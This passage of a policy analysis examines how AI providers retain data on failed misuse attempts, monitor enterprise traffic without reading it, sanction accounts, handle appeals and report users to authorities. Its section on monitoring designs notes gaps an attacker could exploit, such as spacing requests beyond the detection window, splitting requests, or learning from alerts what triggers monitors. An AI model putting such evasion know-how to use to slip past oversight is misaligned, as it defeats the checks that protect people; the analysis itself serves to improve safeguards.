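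In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI, its main competitor, declined to follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests.

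By 2 September, Anthropic had changed its approach. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a similar system that it had designed with more than 100 customers. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. OpenAI began introducing its own system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

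Both companies can still keep data. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the 30-day rule was still its default, and the exemption is temporary. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. It may then store the content in encrypted form and keep it from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. Alternatively, it may let its staff read what the classifiers flag, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks.

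Both new systems also store data for a time, so Anthropic's change of course doesn't mean that it was wrong about detection. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who said that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. The companies disagreed mainly about who should hold the data. In Gogia's account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider the alert.

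### How the new systems work, and what they miss

Convective, a consultancy, describes OpenAI's design from the company's technical guide.

1. An automated system selects an interaction, either because a classifier referred it or because it fell into a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
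3. OpenAI keeps an index that records where they are, but no copy.
4. Automated systems analyse related interactions together.
5. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the customer. Its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it, so they may penalise someone over a false positive that a human reader would have dismissed. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero retention.

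The first step may leave a gap, because an interaction that no classifier refers and that isn't sampled leaves no record to compare with later ones. Brown and colleagues found that the parts of a split-up request are hard to recognise individually, so the system may miss the attacks it is supposed to piece together. OpenAI could reduce the gap by sampling more, but it would then store more harmless conversations.

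Anthropic's system can also keep the activity data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and Anthropic's employees need not review anything. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not stated the window's length. If the window is short, an attacker could evade detection by spacing requests far enough apart.

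Sending alerts to the customer works well if the misuse comes from a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them too. But if the customer is the attacker, such as a front company that asked for help with a weapon, it would receive an alert about its own request and could use it to learn what sets off the monitors. Checking who customers are before granting them these terms would help, but a patient attacker might pass the check.

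Attacks that involve several organisations are also a problem if each customer holds its own records, because someone has to connect a suspicious request at a bank with a similar one at a university. Both companies say they aim to detect misuse across accounts, but it is unclear how far they can do this when the accounts belong to different customers.

Axios reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, paid or free. The hobbyist, the novelist and the user who named a school probably have consumer accounts, so they wouldn't get this protection. Unlike the businesses that got more privacy, most people don't have lawyers or large contracts and can only delete their chats.

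A stronger approach would prevent the provider from reading prompts even while the model processes them. Companies have long encrypted stored data and data in transit, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that a prompt normally becomes readable when a model processes it. Confidential computing runs the model inside protected hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how this hardware signs a certificate of the code it is running, which customers can check against published code before they send a prompt. A misuse detector could run inside the same hardware and release only a score.

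Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads that work at OpenAI, argues that private inference can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals are particularly difficult for failed attempts because so much depends on what the user meant. If nobody at the company can read the conversation, the user has to give up the privacy the system was built to protect to prove their innocence.

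### What records cost users

Stored records can leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes planting fake secrets in two million prompts and watching for anyone who used them. This uncovered three breaches at AI providers, stolen prompts, and ignored zero-retention settings. The study shows that customers can't rely on a retention setting unless someone tests it. It isn't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic leaks data, because the three providers that the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected as a result were small, carrying at most 0.5% of its traffic by Miller's estimate.

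Protected hardware didn't prevent all of this. One of the disconnected companies, Phala, sells confidential computing, but its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Providers could reduce the damage from leaks by storing less, such as a table of scores instead of the conversations, because a thief would learn much less from the scores.

Courts can also demand stored chats, or stop a company from deleting them, even if the company has promised to delete them after 30 days. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order to keep new logs ended that September. Later in the case, the court required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed,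 from users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Companies may find other uses for the records they keep. Anthropic states that it has never trained models on business customers' data without permission, and OpenAI makes a similar commitment for developers. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allowed it to keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed to their use in training. Records of failed attempts would help train a better filter, which is close to the reason for keeping them. They could also help an employer screen applicants or an insurer look for users who ask about overdoses, and a provider should rule out such uses before anyone offers to buy the records.

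Records also affect people who never appear in them, because some avoid a subject when they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from 2012 to 2014. Views fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 that US intelligence agencies were collecting internet users' data on a huge scale, and the longer-term trend also turned downward.

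Reading about al-Qaeda on Wikipedia is legal, so the readers who stayed away were mostly people with ordinary reasons to be curious. But Penney could not randomly choose who heard about the surveillance, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. People may also fear a spy agency more than a software company. On the other hand, chatbot users reveal more than encyclopedia readers do, because they explain why they want to know.

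In the 2026 dispute, some organisations stopped using Anthropic's best models for sensitive work, or never started, after it began keeping data for 30 days. They worried more about contracts and regulators than about suspicion, and they could negotiate, unlike someone with an embarrassing medical question, who may just not ask it. A provider could measure this effect by telling a random group of users exactly how long it keeps flagged chats and comparing how often they and other users ask health questions.

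Fear of being recorded can keep a nurse from asking about overdoses, and it may also keep a poisoner from asking. A provider can't deter the poisoner without some risk of deterring the nurse, but clear rules would help. A nurse who knows that the provider keeps only repeated requests for obviously dangerous help has less reason to worry than one who believes it keeps everything.

### Necessity and time limits

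Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a useful test for such records. It requires companies to collect personal data for specific purposes, to limit it to what those purposes need, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A company therefore can't keep such data just because it might be useful one day. The regulation does permit storage for security if a company can justify it, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violated the GDPR for firms in regulated industries is too broad.

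A provider applying the test to failed attempts has to consider each part of the record separately. To count repeated tries, it needs only a tally linked to an account, so that purpose doesn't justify keeping the full text. To repair a weakness, it needs the wording but not the account. To decide whether to restrict someone, it needs both, but only until it has made the decision and the user has had a chance to appeal. Even with the name removed, a record is still personal data, and still covered by the law, if someone can work out who wrote it.

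The length of storage needs evidence too. Anthropic argues that it must keep data for a meaningful period, but as Help Net Security notes, it has not argued that the period has to be 30 days. The company could settle this by checking the age of the oldest record that each past detection depended on. If nearly every detection used less than ten days of data, 30 days would be too long. If many attackers waited three weeks between requests, 30 days might be about right. Anthropic could publish the result without revealing how any attack worked.

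Providers should also limit how long they keep flagged records, and the limit should depend on the subject, as it should for warnings. If a reviewer finds that a flag was a mistake, the provider should delete the score along with the text, or at least correct the score. Otherwise the error may count against the user long after anyone remembers the request.

### Sharing attacks without names

Providers can get some of the benefit of these records without keeping files on individuals by sharing what they learn about attacks. OpenAI already receives information from security and safety partners to prevent abuse, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could run a shared collection. An entry might contain a jailbreak's wording, its subject, the month of the attempt, and whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped it. When one company blocks a new jailbreak, the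 others could test their own models against it before anyone tries it on them.

Removing the account name is not enough to protect the user. Owen's message about burning down a boatyard identifies both him and his former partner, even without his email address. Someone would have to remove everything but the trick, and discard any prompt where the trick can't be separated from the personal story. Rare cases need extra care, because an unusual request in a language with few speakers may identify one person.

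The pool would also be dangerous if it leaked. A prompt that failed against one model may work on another, so the pool would be a list of promising attacks. Members could instead share fingerprints, which would let them recognise a known prompt without seeing its wording, but they could not use a fingerprint to test their own models. It would be sensible to share fingerprints widely and the full wording only with security teams, after giving companies whose models are still vulnerable time to fix them.

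Pooling can't replace account records in serious cases. If the user in Case C moves to a competitor, the pool may help the new provider refuse the same 300 prompts, but it won't show that they all came from one determined person. That loss is acceptable for the great majority of failed attempts, because the provider had no good reason to follow the person. If the attempt involved a nerve agent, the original provider should keep the text and the account together under strict access controls, and set a date by which a reviewer must justify keeping them or delete them.

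## Warnings, suspensions and bans, and the users they wrongly hit

Once a provider has linked several failed attempts to one account, it can warn the user, pause the account or close it. Sometimes it will act against the wrong person, often someone who only asked an odd question or works in an unusual field. Even a very accurate detector makes many such mistakes when dangerous users are rare.

### What providers do to accounts

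OpenAI can warn users, suspend their accounts temporarily, or close them permanently. Its help page lists circumventing security controls among the reasons for closure. Some warnings set a deadline for correcting the problem. Discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself mean a user will lose their account.

In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. People typically review violations that could end an account and also handle appeals.

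Anthropic gives three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and breaches of its terms of service. It can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, so people whose own accounts are in good standing may lose access.

A ban does little if the user can sign up again, so companies also try to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on a wave of ChatGPT bans in early November, describes new limits on how many paid accounts can share a device. These limits make it harder to get a new account, but they can also affect families who share a computer.

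OpenAI's newest sanction can apply to users who haven't requested anything forbidden. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it plans to end any user's chat if they seem to be fixating on violence, and possibly pause their account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't define the warning signs or publish the number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned. The company has promised a first report on its violence safeguards in early 2027.

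A pause is a sensible response to someone who may be working up to an attack, because it interrupts them without permanently closing their account. But many people bring up violence repeatedly for other reasons. The novelist in Case B may spend months writing about one murder. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, and talk about these thoughts because they find them horrifying. If ChatGPT ends the conversation, they may take it as proof that they are dangerous.

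Wrongly penalizing a teenager can have consequences at home. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar notices for when it pauses an account.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people planning serious harm. Its detector flags 90% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else. A human reviewer then reads each flagged conversation and upholds the flags on 90% of the dangerous users and 2% of the harmless ones.

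| | Planning serious harm | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 99,999 |
| Still flagged after review | 810 | About 2,000 |

Only 900 of the roughly 100,900 users the detector flags are dangerous, or less than 1%, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. Review raises the share to 810 out of 2,810, or about 29%. A provider that banned everyone still flagged after review would ban more than two harmless users for every dangerous one, and would miss 190 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

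The same detector's flags would be right much more often for a rule that many people break. If a million of the 100 million accounts tried a jailbreak and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag 900,000 of them and 99,000 others, so about 90% of its flags would be right. A provider can therefore be fairly sure that a flagged user tried to bypass a safeguard and still have almost no reason to think the user is planning an attack.

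The 29% figure assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. They probably aren't, because both judge the same words. A harmless conversation that fools the detector probably looks dangerous, like a realistic story about a poisoning, and it may fool a person too. If reviewers wrongly upheld the flags on 20% of the harmless users instead of 2%, only 4% of the people still flagged would be dangerous. A provider should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate on conversations the detector has flagged, because a test on ordinary chats would make the reviewers look more accurate than they are.

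Reviewing the flags in this example at ten minutes each would also take about 16,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Tired reviewers with a long queue will probably make more mistakes, and they may start to trust the detector over their own judgment.

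### How sure a provider should be

Whether 29% is enough depends on what the provider means to do. Let *p* be the probability that the user is really dangerous, *C* the cost of acting against an innocent user, and *B* the benefit of acting against a dangerous one. On average, acting gains *p* × *B* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is larger than the cost when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*.

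| Cost to benefit | Act when the probability is above | A response that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1:99 | 1% | A polite warning |
| 1:9 | 10% | A short pause |
| 1:1 | 50% | A permanent ban |

By these thresholds, an unreviewed flag, at 0.9%, falls just short of justifying even the warning. After review, the flag is at 29%, which would justify the pause but not the ban.

*B* is only the benefit that the sanction adds to the refusal. After a failed attempt, the model has already withheld the answer, so the benefit of a ban is that it prevents further attempts on that service. Banning the account in Case C, which kept trying, could have a large benefit, while banning the hobbyist in Case A, who has already left, would have almost none.

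Harsher responses need stronger evidence because they usually increase *C* by more than they increase *B*. A mistaken warning wastes a few minutes and irritates the user, while a mistaken ban can take away their notes, their unfinished work and a tool their job depends on. A ban may prevent only a little more harm than a milder restriction.

Suppose that blocking an account from all questions about toxic chemicals has a harm of 1 if the user is innocent and a benefit of 60 if the user is dangerous, while a ban has a harm of 10 and a benefit of 66. A provider that is 29% sure the user is dangerous should block the topic and leave the rest of the account alone. Moving from the block to the ban adds 9 to the harm and only 6 to the benefit, so the ban is better only if the provider is more than 60% sure. Comparing the ban with doing nothing gives a threshold of 13%, which is too low because it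 ignores the option of a block.

This reasoning permits wronging an innocent person if the benefit is large enough, which one could object to, although someone who thinks the wrong is serious can set *C* very high. A more practical problem is that the provider chooses the numbers but suffers little of the harm from a mistaken ban. It loses a subscription, while the user may lose months of work. Newspapers also report on attackers a company failed to stop, but rarely on a nurse it banned by mistake. Left to itself, a company will probably set its thresholds too low, so it should have people outside the enforcement team check them.

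### Error rates per message and per person

Published error rates for AI safeguards mostly concern single exchanges. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, in early 2025, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The version Perez and Sharma described in 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic. Some of those refusals were correct, so the false positive rate must be lower.

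If a filter had an independent 0.05% chance of mistakenly blocking each exchange, someone with 1,000 exchanges a year would have a 39% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Penalising users for a single block would therefore be unreasonable, even with a filter this accurate.

Waiting for several blocks before acting helps, but less than it seems to. Mistaken blocks fall on the same people again and again, so a user is more likely to get three in a year than if the mistakes were independent. A toxicologist may trigger a chemical weapons filter every week, though most users never will. Counting violations makes the toxicologist look like a persistent offender who ignores warnings. A reviewer should therefore check whether one innocent explanation covers all the flags, rather than treat ten flags as ten separate pieces of evidence.

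Laboratory tests can also make a filter look more reliable than it will be in use. In the test of the filter Jev, about 96% of the blocks were correct. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful prompts, so a much larger share of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes.

None of these figures gives the share of bans that are wrong, because a ban also depends on the reviewer, the account's history and the company's rules. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should eventually help, because it requires online services to report the error rates of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. So far the reports contain little that is relevant to bans. OpenAI's report for 2024 describes training and checks for its reviewers but gives no numerical error rate for closing accounts. The overview to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives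 no error rates either, and the report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

### Users who say they lost accounts by mistake

People who work in security are especially likely to trigger a filter for cyberattacks, because they study the same techniques attackers use. In an unconfirmed account, a doctoral student who researches the security of language models said that harmless academic prompts had triggered a "cyber abuse" flag. The student lost access to their conversations and prepaid credit, and received an automated message saying the decision was final. Some hours later, a specialist at OpenAI read the research logs and cleared the student.

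If this is what happened, the human review worked, but it came after the penalty. The student would have lost nothing if the specialist had read the logs before the system closed the account. A company may need to act at once when someone seems to be in the middle of an attack, but it can use a temporary hold and call a decision "final" only when a person has made it.

Corrections can also go wrong. In *Account Deactivated*, another user describes appealing a closure and being told that it was a mistake and that OpenAI would restore access. The user never got access back, and in July 2026 OpenAI wrote again to say it was upholding its decision to issue a warning. This too is only the user's side of the story. The two replies might concern different decisions, since a company can reverse a closure and still stand by a warning, but a user who is still locked out can hardly be expected to know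 that.

According to Sina, the accounts hit hardest in the November wave of bans included ones that users had registered in bulk, bought at another country's lower price or used to resell access. Some users with ordinary habits believed that OpenAI had banned them because its system linked them to accounts it had already closed. OpenAI didn't explain the bans publicly, so outsiders can't tell how many of them were right. Linking accounts helps against someone who keeps signing up again, but it also multiplies mistakes. If a company wrongly bans one person in a shared office and then bans nine colleagues because they used the same payment card, it has wrongly banned ten people.

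### What 11.4 million bans can tell us

Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025) give figures for two earlier periods.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
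|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold in early 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show why reversals grew faster. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more generous or more thorough, or it may have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as signing up from the wrong country.

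Anthropic's ban figures also don't show how many people it banned for misuse. The two reports from 2026 include bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, whereas the two from 2025 mention only its usage policy. A spammer with 10,000 automatically created accounts could add 10,000 bans without asking the model for anything harmful. The wider description already applied to the second half of 2025, so it can't by itself explain the later jump.

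Anthropic's reversal rate for bans, which is 10.6% or about 0.37% depending on the denominator, does not measure how often its bans were wrong.

The share of appeals that succeed covers only people who appealed, and fewer than 4% of banned accounts did in early 2026. It may overstate the rate of wrongful bans, because innocent people may be more willing to appeal than guilty ones. The share of bans reversed would understate that rate, because it counts every account that didn't appeal as rightly banned. Many of those accounts may be bots, but other users may have opened an account elsewhere, missed the email or assumed that nobody would read their appeal.

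Two invented companies show how little the ratio reveals. Each bans a million accounts and reverses 4,000 of the bans.

- At the first company, 5,000 bans were wrong. Of those users, 80% appealed, and reviewers restored all their accounts.
- At the second, 50,000 bans were wrong. Only 10% of those users appealed, and reviewers restored 80% of their accounts.

Both companies report four reversals per 1,000 bans, but the second made ten times as many mistakes. It might report a lower reversal rate than the first if its appeal form were harder to find.

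Social media companies publish similar figures, which some people read as error rates. In an analysis of large platforms' reports under the DSA, Maynard finds that companies reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on, and calls this the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". That may be true, but the figure covers only the decisions that users contested.

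Other counts of appeals give very different results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. Independent bodies that settle disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reported overturning more than three-quarters, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In some of those cases the user won by default because the platform had never sent the disputed content. The figures depend heavily on who appeals, who judges and what happens when a company doesn't respond.

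OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts warnings as suspensions. Someone who took the suspension figures literally would think that OpenAI had locked out users it had only warned.

A company could estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of its bans, whether or not anyone appealed, and mixing in accounts it hadn't banned. Experienced reviewers would then judge each account without knowing which had been banned. As a hypothetical example, if they thought 50 of 1,000 bans were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean about 570,000 mistakes, compared with the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed. The true rate could be far lower. The company should also publish a separate rate for each kind of ban, because a low rate for spam accounts could hide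 a high one for people accused of planning violence.

### Do bans stop anyone?

The benefit *B* in the decision rule depends on what dangerous users do after a ban. They may give up, open another account or move to another model. Other people may also behave better because they fear being banned too.

The chance of getting caught seems to deter crime more than the size of the penalty does. In a 2013 review of decades of research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that certain punishment deters people than that severe punishment does. A programme in Hawaii that gave people on probation a short, prompt jail stay for each violation seemed to confirm this, but a later trial at four sites on the American mainland found little improvement over ordinary probation.

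For AI providers, this evidence favours quick, predictable warnings over rare, drastic bans. Shavell's model leads to a similar conclusion, because an AI company cannot make its penalties very severe but can detect most refused attempts. Users also have to know that the company noticed their attempt. The men in Prichard and colleagues' trials who turned back from a website had just read a warning, and a line in the terms of service would probably have had much less effect.

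Wrongful bans weaken deterrence, because a penalty deters people only if breaking the rules makes them more likely to receive it. Suppose a security researcher would lose 10 units of value from a ban, and attacking a model without permission carries an 80% chance of one. The expected loss is 8. But if researchers who follow every rule still face a 30% chance of a ban, their expected loss is 3, so obeying the rules saves them only 5. Reducing wrongful bans would strengthen the incentive to follow the rules without making the penalty harsher.

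The most obvious way around a ban is to open a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Providers can look for the same payment card, device or phone number, which probably stops many people who act on impulse, but a determined user can borrow or buy an account. That user will also be more careful the second time, so the ban may make their misuse harder to detect.

Users can also move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user who runs one at home has no account to lose, and no company sees the conversation. A ban by a commercial provider achieves less as these models improve. But running the strongest ones takes expensive equipment or a rented server, and people who want an easy answer may not bother.

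Studies of social media give some idea of how people respond to bans. In 2015, Reddit closed two large forums devoted to mocking fat people and abusing Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many members left Reddit, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later followed two other communities that had moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both became less active, but the remaining members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

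Bans on AI users are likely to work less well than Reddit's bans on forums. A banned forum loses its appeal if half its members don't follow it to a new address, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will answer. The Reddit research does suggest that bans deter casual users more than committed ones.

The decision rule can take all this into account. Suppose a sanction does 1 unit of harm if the user is innocent and prevents 9 units if it stops a dangerous one. The threshold for imposing it is then a 10% chance that the user is dangerous. If the sanction stops only one dangerous user in three, it prevents an average of 3 units of harm per dangerous user, and the threshold rises to 25%. The easier it is for users to come back or go elsewhere, the more certain a provider should be before it bans them.

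A provider could test whether its bans reduce misuse on its own service by comparing accounts just above and just below the cut-off. If it bans users whose risk score is above 0.90, those at 0.91 and 0.89 are probably very similar. The provider could compare how often the banned users return under new names with how often the others attempt misuse again. It couldn't see who had moved to a competitor.

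### Notice, reasons and appeal

A fair process begins by telling users what has happened. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users with details and reasons. Its help page implies that notice normally arrives by email, and directs people who have lost access without one to the support team. In the November wave, many users complained that they had received no notice and learned of the ban only when they tried to log in.

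The notice should give the reason. A message saying only that an account "violated our policies" is almost useless to a nurse who asked about overdoses, because she can't explain a conversation without knowing which one was flagged. Someone whose account was hacked needs the date and time even more, since these may show that they were asleep or on a plane when the request was sent.

The usual objection to telling users why they were banned is that it helps attackers. A person who learns that one message triggered a ban and another didn't can work out what the filter looks for, and with enough accounts could do so quite precisely. This is a real risk for suspicious patterns that a provider has noticed without telling the user, such as a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to an attack.

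The objection that explanations help attackers is much weaker for failed attempts. The refusal has already shown the attacker immediately which request didn't work, so an email a day later naming the rule and the date adds very little. It helps the innocent user, who may have had fifty refusals over a year without thinking about any of them. A provider can give the rule, the date and a general description such as "repeated requests for help making a toxic gas", and leave out the score, the threshold and the words that triggered the filter. If the description would spoil an investigation into a serious threat, the provider can withhold it for a limited time, provided that a second reviewer agrees.

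A human reviewer should read the conversation before a permanent ban, preferably before seeing the detector's score. A reviewer who has seen "weapons, 0.97" tends to look for evidence of weapons. Software can safely make more of the decisions to ban users for uploading known abuse images or creating thousands of spam accounts, because those decisions don't depend on what the user meant.

Appeals should be decided by a deadline, by someone who didn't make the original decision. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 80 full-time reviewers half a year, which a large AI company can afford. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that responses are taking longer than normal. A slow appeal does little harm if the user has only received a warning, but someone who loses access to a model they use for work may have to replace it long before a reply comes, and winning the appeal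 would then be too late to help.

OpenAI also warns in its complaints policy that misusing the process, such as by submitting obviously unfounded notices, may lead to action. Companies need protection against people who file the same complaint repeatedly. But a user who has just lost an account over a misunderstanding might reasonably wonder whether a second appeal will make things worse. OpenAI could state that an honest appeal never counts against anyone, even if it fails.

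Users should be able to retrieve their work while an appeal is pending. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation. Export access greatly reduces the harm of a mistaken ban and hardly helps an attacker, whose refused requests produced nothing worth exporting. Providers should also refund unused credit unless the customer obtained it by fraud.

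European users may also be able to challenge a ban out of court. Article 21 of the DSA lets people take disputes with online platforms to an independent body, and DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that five such bodies have handled tens of thousands of eligible disputes. It is less clear how much this helps someone banned over a private conversation with a chatbot, because the law was written mainly for services where people publish things to one another.

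The researcher in Case E would benefit from such a process without escaping responsibility. The notice would name the rule against unauthorised testing, and the researcher could reply with a dated test plan and a draft report of the flaw. A reviewer might then replace the ban with a warning and an invitation to apply for approved access. If the researcher had instead posted working jailbreaks for strangers to use, the reviewer would have good grounds to keep the account closed after the same notice and appeal.

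## Telling the police or other authorities

A provider can undo a mistaken ban by restoring the account, but it can't undo a police visit prompted by a mistaken referral. After a referral, the police decide whether to search a home or make an arrest, and the provider may never learn how the case ended.

### What the law requires, permits and forbids

The clearest duty to report in US law concerns child sexual abuse. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, online providers must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they have actual knowledge of "facts or circumstances from which there is an apparent violation" of certain federal laws. These laws cover making, sharing and possessing abuse material and, since 2024, child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000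 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that.

The rule for future crimes is weaker. If the facts indicate that one of these offences "may be planned or imminent", the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

A refused prompt fits neither rule well. Federal law punishes attempts to make abuse material, but a refused request produces no image, and it is unclear whether the prompt alone is an apparent violation. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks US states to make deliberate attempts clearly punishable even when safeguards block the result. OpenAI already reports users who try to generate such material, so a change in the law would mostly affect what prosecutors can do afterwards.

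For other dangers, US law mainly limits what a provider may disclose. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from revealing their contents. Section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and covers only disclosure to American federal, state and local authorities, which may be why tips about users abroad tend to go through the FBI.

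Lawyers can reasonably doubt that the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind. One part protects messages that a service carries between people. But a chatbot user writes to the company's own system, and the Act lets the intended recipient of a message disclose it. Another part protects data that customers send to a company for storage or processing. This part fits chatbots better, but it doesn't apply if the company is also allowed to look at the data for other purposes, as many AI providers are. Section 2258A defines providers in the same terms, so the same doubt applies to the duty to report child abuse.

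If the Act doesn't apply, a company's own promises may be the main limit on what it tells the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The Act's emergency exception doesn't mention property. In the invented case of Owen, who planned to burn down a boatyard while the watchman was away, a provider bound by the Act would have to believe that the fire endangered someone to use the exception. It could well believe this, since people sleep on boats and firefighters die in fires.

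The European Union imposes a broader duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place or is "likely to take place". But the article applies only to services that store information at a user's request, and it is uncertain how much of a private chatbot conversation this covers. The law also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and a company that doesn't check their conversations has nothing to report.

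Canadian privacy law would probably not have stopped OpenAI from calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. The federal law covering private companies lets a business disclose personal information to an authority on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. It also allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. A company that uses the emergency exception must notify the person whose information it disclosed in writing without delay, which American law doesn't require.

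### Can a court create a duty to warn?

Several lawsuits filed since the Tumbler Ridge killings could create duties for AI providers that the emergency exception does not. Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those cases.

Families of victims of a shooting at Florida State University have filed a separate suit, which concerns successful misuse. They allege that ChatGPT advised the attacker on weapons, timing and how to cause more casualties, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026). Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, according to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database. If the families' allegations are true, a court could hold OpenAI responsible for what its model supplied without deciding whether a company must report a user it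 refused to help.

American courts don't usually hold people liable for failing to warn of someone else's crime, but they make exceptions for special relationships. The best-known exception is for therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

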